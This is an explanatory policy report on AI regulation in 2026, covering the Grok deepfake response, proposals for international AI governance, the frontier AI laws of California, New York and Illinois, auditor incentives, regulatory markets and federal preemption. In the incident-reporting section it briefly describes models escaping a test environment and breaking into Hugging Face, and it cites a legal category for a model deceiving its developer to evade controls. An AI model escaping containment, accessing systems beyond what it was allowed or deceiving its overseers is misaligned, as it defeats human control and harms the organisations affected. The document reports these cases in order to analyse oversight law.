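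The French investigation continued into the spring, when prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. Indonesia was still blocking Grok in late January and warned that it might make the ban permanent, according to the OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Deepfake Sexual Content Concerns* (2026).

The Indonesian government protected its public from the tool within two weeks, but also blocked every lawful use of Grok. The slower European procedures give the company a right to reply and could produce a detailed ruling. But most of the reduction in harmful images on X happened before any regulator had found a breach.

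Action against one large company also leaves many small ones operating. Nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after its ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms.

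In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. They confirmed that manipulated pictures were still online for only eight members, all women, and some of the other results were pages that just used a politician's name. Most of the harm was on small sites, often based offshore, which the DSA's strongest duties do not cover.

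They also found that the United States and Britain require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline.

### Proposals for common rules

*The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the case as evidence that AI needs international regulation. The argument is strongest for altered photographs that cross borders, because no country alone can protect its people from users abroad. It is weaker for the gap around Grok's separate app, because British and European lawmakers can close that gap themselves. The American and British 48-hour deadlines also show that countries can adopt similar rules without a treaty.

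The international proposals of 2026 are mainly about the loss of human control over advanced AI, not about images. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU supports it. The United States opposes international regulation because it fears it would hinder innovation, and President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in the autumn that talks were under way in forums such as the G7.

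Britain's proposal is newer. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency, so it is not yet an agreed text.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines whether having several international bodies helps or hinders AI governance. When many bodies cover one subject, governments can choose among them, as firms choose among certifiers. This is called forum shopping. Rich countries did it with intellectual property, resisting talks in a United Nations trade body that developing countries preferred and eventually moving the issue to the World Trade Organization. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind, so forum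 shopping tends to favour powerful states.

Changing venue can also restart a stalled negotiation. Campaigners against landmines left a slow forum and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, and opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. Countries can also reach agreement faster in several smaller venues than in one large one. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months.

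A single strong body would leave less room for forum shopping, but it would take longer to create, and a badly designed one could block better efforts. A single body would also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a poorly designed central body could be worse than having many bodies.

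The two 2026 proposals differ on that choice. The 22 countries behind the monitoring body could agree on demanding standards more easily than a larger group, but without American cooperation the body would have little access to the laboratories that build most of the leading models. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a compact reached there would cover nearly all of those laboratories, but its standards would probably have to be less demanding.

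## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal safety law for the most capable AI models, so three states have written their own. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 phases in its main duties from then until January 2028. AI companies have warned since 2024 that such laws would drive developers away, so these three laws are a test of whether a developer could avoid regulation by moving.

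### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their definitions, often word for word. All three cover "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply to large developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a parent company cannot avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

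A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk". The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that only their own staff use, which the EU's AI Act largely leaves out.

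| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
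| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |

The audit requirement is the main difference between the Illinois and California laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns as another way Illinois goes beyond California. But California's SB 53 already requires one, with the same monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors.

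A developer active in all three states gains little from California's longer deadline, because it must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours anyway. The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadline. Three of its four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, only the fourth category could plausibly have applied, and whether it did was debatable.

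The fines are small. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and the EU could fine the same company about five times as much for breaching its rules on general-purpose models. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the state penalties.

### What ties a developer to each state

SB 53 doesn't mention where a developer has its headquarters, staff or customers. It covers companies that train a large enough model, with stricter duties for those that also earn enough revenue. The RAISE Act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Illinois uses a similar test for its disclosure statement, but its sections on frameworks and audits don't mention location.

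Deploying a model means making it available for someone else to use, so a Texas company that offers its chatbot to New Yorkers is deploying a model in New York. If a company moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin, it would have a new address on its disclosure statement, but its obligations would otherwise change little.

American courts generally let a state set conditions for what people sell there. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. No court appears to have applied that reasoning to frontier AI. California's frontier AI law would be easiest to challenge if California enforced it against a company with no users, staff or computers in the state.

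A developer could avoid most of the duties by withdrawing its models from California, New York and Illinois, but this would be expensive. The three states have about 72 million of the country's 340 million people, or 21%. A developer with $500 million in annual American sales, spread evenly by population, would lose about $105 million a year in sales by leaving them, which is 35 times the largest fine for a single violation. It would also have to stop business customers from running its models there.

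Moving research could matter more than moving headquarters. If a company trained a new model in Texas and only its Texas staff used it, the RAISE Act would not cover that model, even if the company sold older ones in New York. The California and Illinois laws, as worded, would still cover it, although a court might doubt whether either state could regulate a model never used there. Moving research could therefore weaken oversight of internal models, which may be a company's most capable.

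The states' own finances give them little reason to be lenient. Under New York's RAISE Act, developers share the running costs of the office that regulates them, so if one left, the others would pay more and the office's budget would not shrink. Illinois has the same arrangement. New York's banking department, by contrast, lost 27% of its revenue when JPMorgan Chase changed charter. That department was later absorbed into the Department of Financial Services, which now houses the RAISE Act office.

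### What companies said and what they did

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, went further than SB 53. It covered models trained with at least $100 million of computing power and would have required developers to set up safety programmes before training, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Eight members of Congress from California warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

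Wiener replied that the bill applied to companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, and that technology companies had wrongly made the same prediction about the state's privacy law. The industry was divided. Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it, although he had announced a month earlier that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas over a California law on schools and gender identity. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which he described as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

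OpenAI had given a similar warning in Europe. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating there if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company later signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose models. Other companies did withhold products from Europe, usually for less than a year.

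Relocation came up again in California over OpenAI's change of corporate structure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if officials blocked the change, though OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The company committed to staying when California's attorney general settled the matter that October.

No developer appears to have moved its headquarters or withdrawn a model from California because of SB 53, which had been in force for eleven months by December 2026. This is weak evidence of how developers would respond to stricter laws. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to do what the leading ones already did voluntarily, as its preamble notes, so few had much reason to leave. SB 1047 might have given them more reason, but it never became law, so its effect can't be observed.

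### Did the threats weaken the laws?

Critics argue that a threat to leave is mainly a bargaining tool. Companies can easily make one, and legislators cannot tell whether it is sincere until they pass the law. Companies also have cheaper ways to resist a rule than moving. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund that campaigned for a national standard and against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

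The laws became weaker as they moved through the legislatures. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not require them. Later amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, according to the same committee's list of changes. In New York, negotiators dropped audits, whistleblower protections and higher fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

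These changes fit the critics' account, but they don't show that fear of relocation caused them. The committee attributed the 2030 date to the small number of AI auditors. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators who feared losing companies might have given the same reasons in public.

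Illinois required audits in July 2026, after California and New York had dropped them, which is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Illinois lawmakers may have felt they had less to lose because none of the largest developers has its headquarters there, but that doesn't explain why New York, which isn't home to any of them either, dropped audits.

### What differing laws cost

Companies also reasonably complain about the cost of complying with many laws at once. Before New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, the act defined a large developer by computing costs while California used revenue, so a company could count as large in one state but not the other. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* expects the change to ease compliance for companies active in both states. However, Hochul's amendments also lightened the act's requirements.

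The remaining differences look manageable for a company with $500 million in revenue. It must learn several reporting channels, file two kinds of disclosure statement and pay for one audit. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, sees the three laws as an emerging national standard for transparency. No one seems to have published a figure for what the three laws cost a developer.

The companies' argument would be stronger if many more states passed similar laws. Illinois accepts compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but its law does not provide for accepting an audit done for another state. If 20 states copied Illinois and interpreted their laws differently, a developer might need 20 reports on the same framework. Security would also suffer, because each state would hold confidential summaries of what a company's unreleased models could do, and the summaries could leak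 from any of them.

A conflict between laws would be worse than duplication. If one state ordered a developer to publish details of a dangerous capability and another ordered it to keep them secret, the developer could not comply with both. The three existing laws avoid this by allowing developers to redact material for security reasons. They also let developers meet the incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal scheme, if the state designates one.

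### Choosing an auditor in Illinois

A developer cannot choose which of the three states supervises it, but in Illinois it chooses and pays its auditor. The law has several safeguards:

- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The fee may not depend on the audit's result.
- The auditor must be competent, including through experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.
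- The auditor must have access to the materials reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.
- The report must describe its methods, name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

These rules forbid the most blatant conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a clean report, but auditors still want to be hired again. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification for false reports, yet they kept filing them until researchers changed who picked them, who paid them and who checked their work.

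In some ways the Illinois rules are looser than those in Gujarat or in European device certification. The state doesn't license auditors or limit how many years an auditor can serve the same client, and nobody repeats a sample of the auditor's tests. The law also doesn't say whether a consulting contract counts as a financial interest, so a firm might help write a framework and then audit it. A developer that dismisses a critical auditor doesn't have to tell the next one, while a European device maker must declare earlier refusals.

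The small number of customers makes the pressure worse. In a hypothetical market with eight large developers and four audit firms with two clients each, an auditor that lost one client would lose half its income from this work. A European device certifier with 68 certificates, the median at the end of 2025, could offend one maker at much less risk.

The auditor also checks the developer mostly against a framework that the developer wrote. A company that promises to test every model for ten dangerous capabilities but tests for nine has departed from its framework, even though it tests for more than a company that promises five and tests for all five. Because a developer can be fined for failing to follow its framework, it has a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks limits this, since customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them, but they cannot easily tell whether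 a vague promise hides weak practice.

The Illinois audit is still better than none. An outsider has to sign a report on whether the company did what it said, and employees know that somebody will ask them about it. A lazy auditor may miss a concealed failure, but the audit makes it harder for a company to openly ignore a published promise. Illinois lawmakers could strengthen the system by assigning auditors to companies or having a second firm recheck a random sample of the auditors' findings.

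### Regulatory markets

Some researchers would go further and make private oversight bodies compete under government supervision. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea, which they call regulatory markets, in 2019. It works in four steps:

1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident.
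2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those results.
3. The law requires each developer to buy supervision from one of them. The developer chooses, and the private regulators compete on price and on how well their methods work.
4. The government checks results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short.

Private regulation is attractive because governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models and to update rules as fast as the technology changes. A private regulator could pay higher salaries and develop new tests, and developers could leave a regulator that demanded pointless paperwork.

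Competition for clients can weaken certification, as it did for devices in Europe, where in 2012 some notified bodies attracted clients by promising easy approval. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government judge regulators by their results, which European states largely failed to do. The threat of losing their licence is meant to make leniency unprofitable for regulators.

This safeguard works well for frequent, measurable harms, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice, but badly for rare disasters. If a lax regulator has four clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year (again an invented figure), the chance that none of them causes one in five years is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The government would most likely see a clean record and renew the licence.

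To make a regulatory market work for catastrophic risk, a government would need to measure how carefully private regulators work before a disaster happens. It could plant known faults in test models and see which regulators find them, much as the *BMJ*'s reporters did with their fake hip. It could also limit how often a developer may switch regulators and make every regulator disclose why a client left. Each measure would require some of the government expertise that the proposal was meant to make less necessary.

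*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, released by the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, includes a section on audits by "independent verification organizations".

### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to use funding conditions against them.

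An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that no agency can do so either. This is broadly right, though courts have let some federal regulations override state law where Congress gave the agency that power. No court appears to have struck down any of the three frontier laws.

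Congress is therefore the more important venue. The June draft, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The advocacy group Public Knowledge objected that the draft would stop states from passing even light transparency rules. In July the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

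The revised bill overrides state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers, and leaves states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge now supports it. Americans for Responsible Innovation is more reserved in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The narrower clause does little to protect the three frontier laws, because they deal only with catastrophic risk.

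Federal preemption of the state laws could raise or lower protection, depending on what replaces them. Ten years without state enforcement or a federal standard would have lowered it everywhere. The FRONTIER Act would raise it in most of the country, since 47 states have no comparable law and only Illinois requires audits. Californians and New Yorkers would gain audits. People in Illinois would have their audit rule replaced by a federal one, which would be better if the federal government did more to stop developers from picking lenient auditors.

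A federal override might still weaken enforcement. From 2028, when all three state laws will apply in full, three attorneys general could each act against a developer that breaks similar rules. If each independently had a 20% chance of pursuing a given breach, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. To match that, a single federal office would have to be more than twice as likely to act as each state. States would also lose the power to tighten their rules after a disaster, unless the override expired, as it would have under the June draft.

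Illinois's approach can reduce duplication without weakening the state's requirements. A developer may follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule has equivalent requirements for incident reports and independent audits. If Congress passed a weaker rule without overriding state laws, the Illinois rule would still apply.

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and has been before House committees since 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, argues that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it,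 and by then New York's law will be in force.
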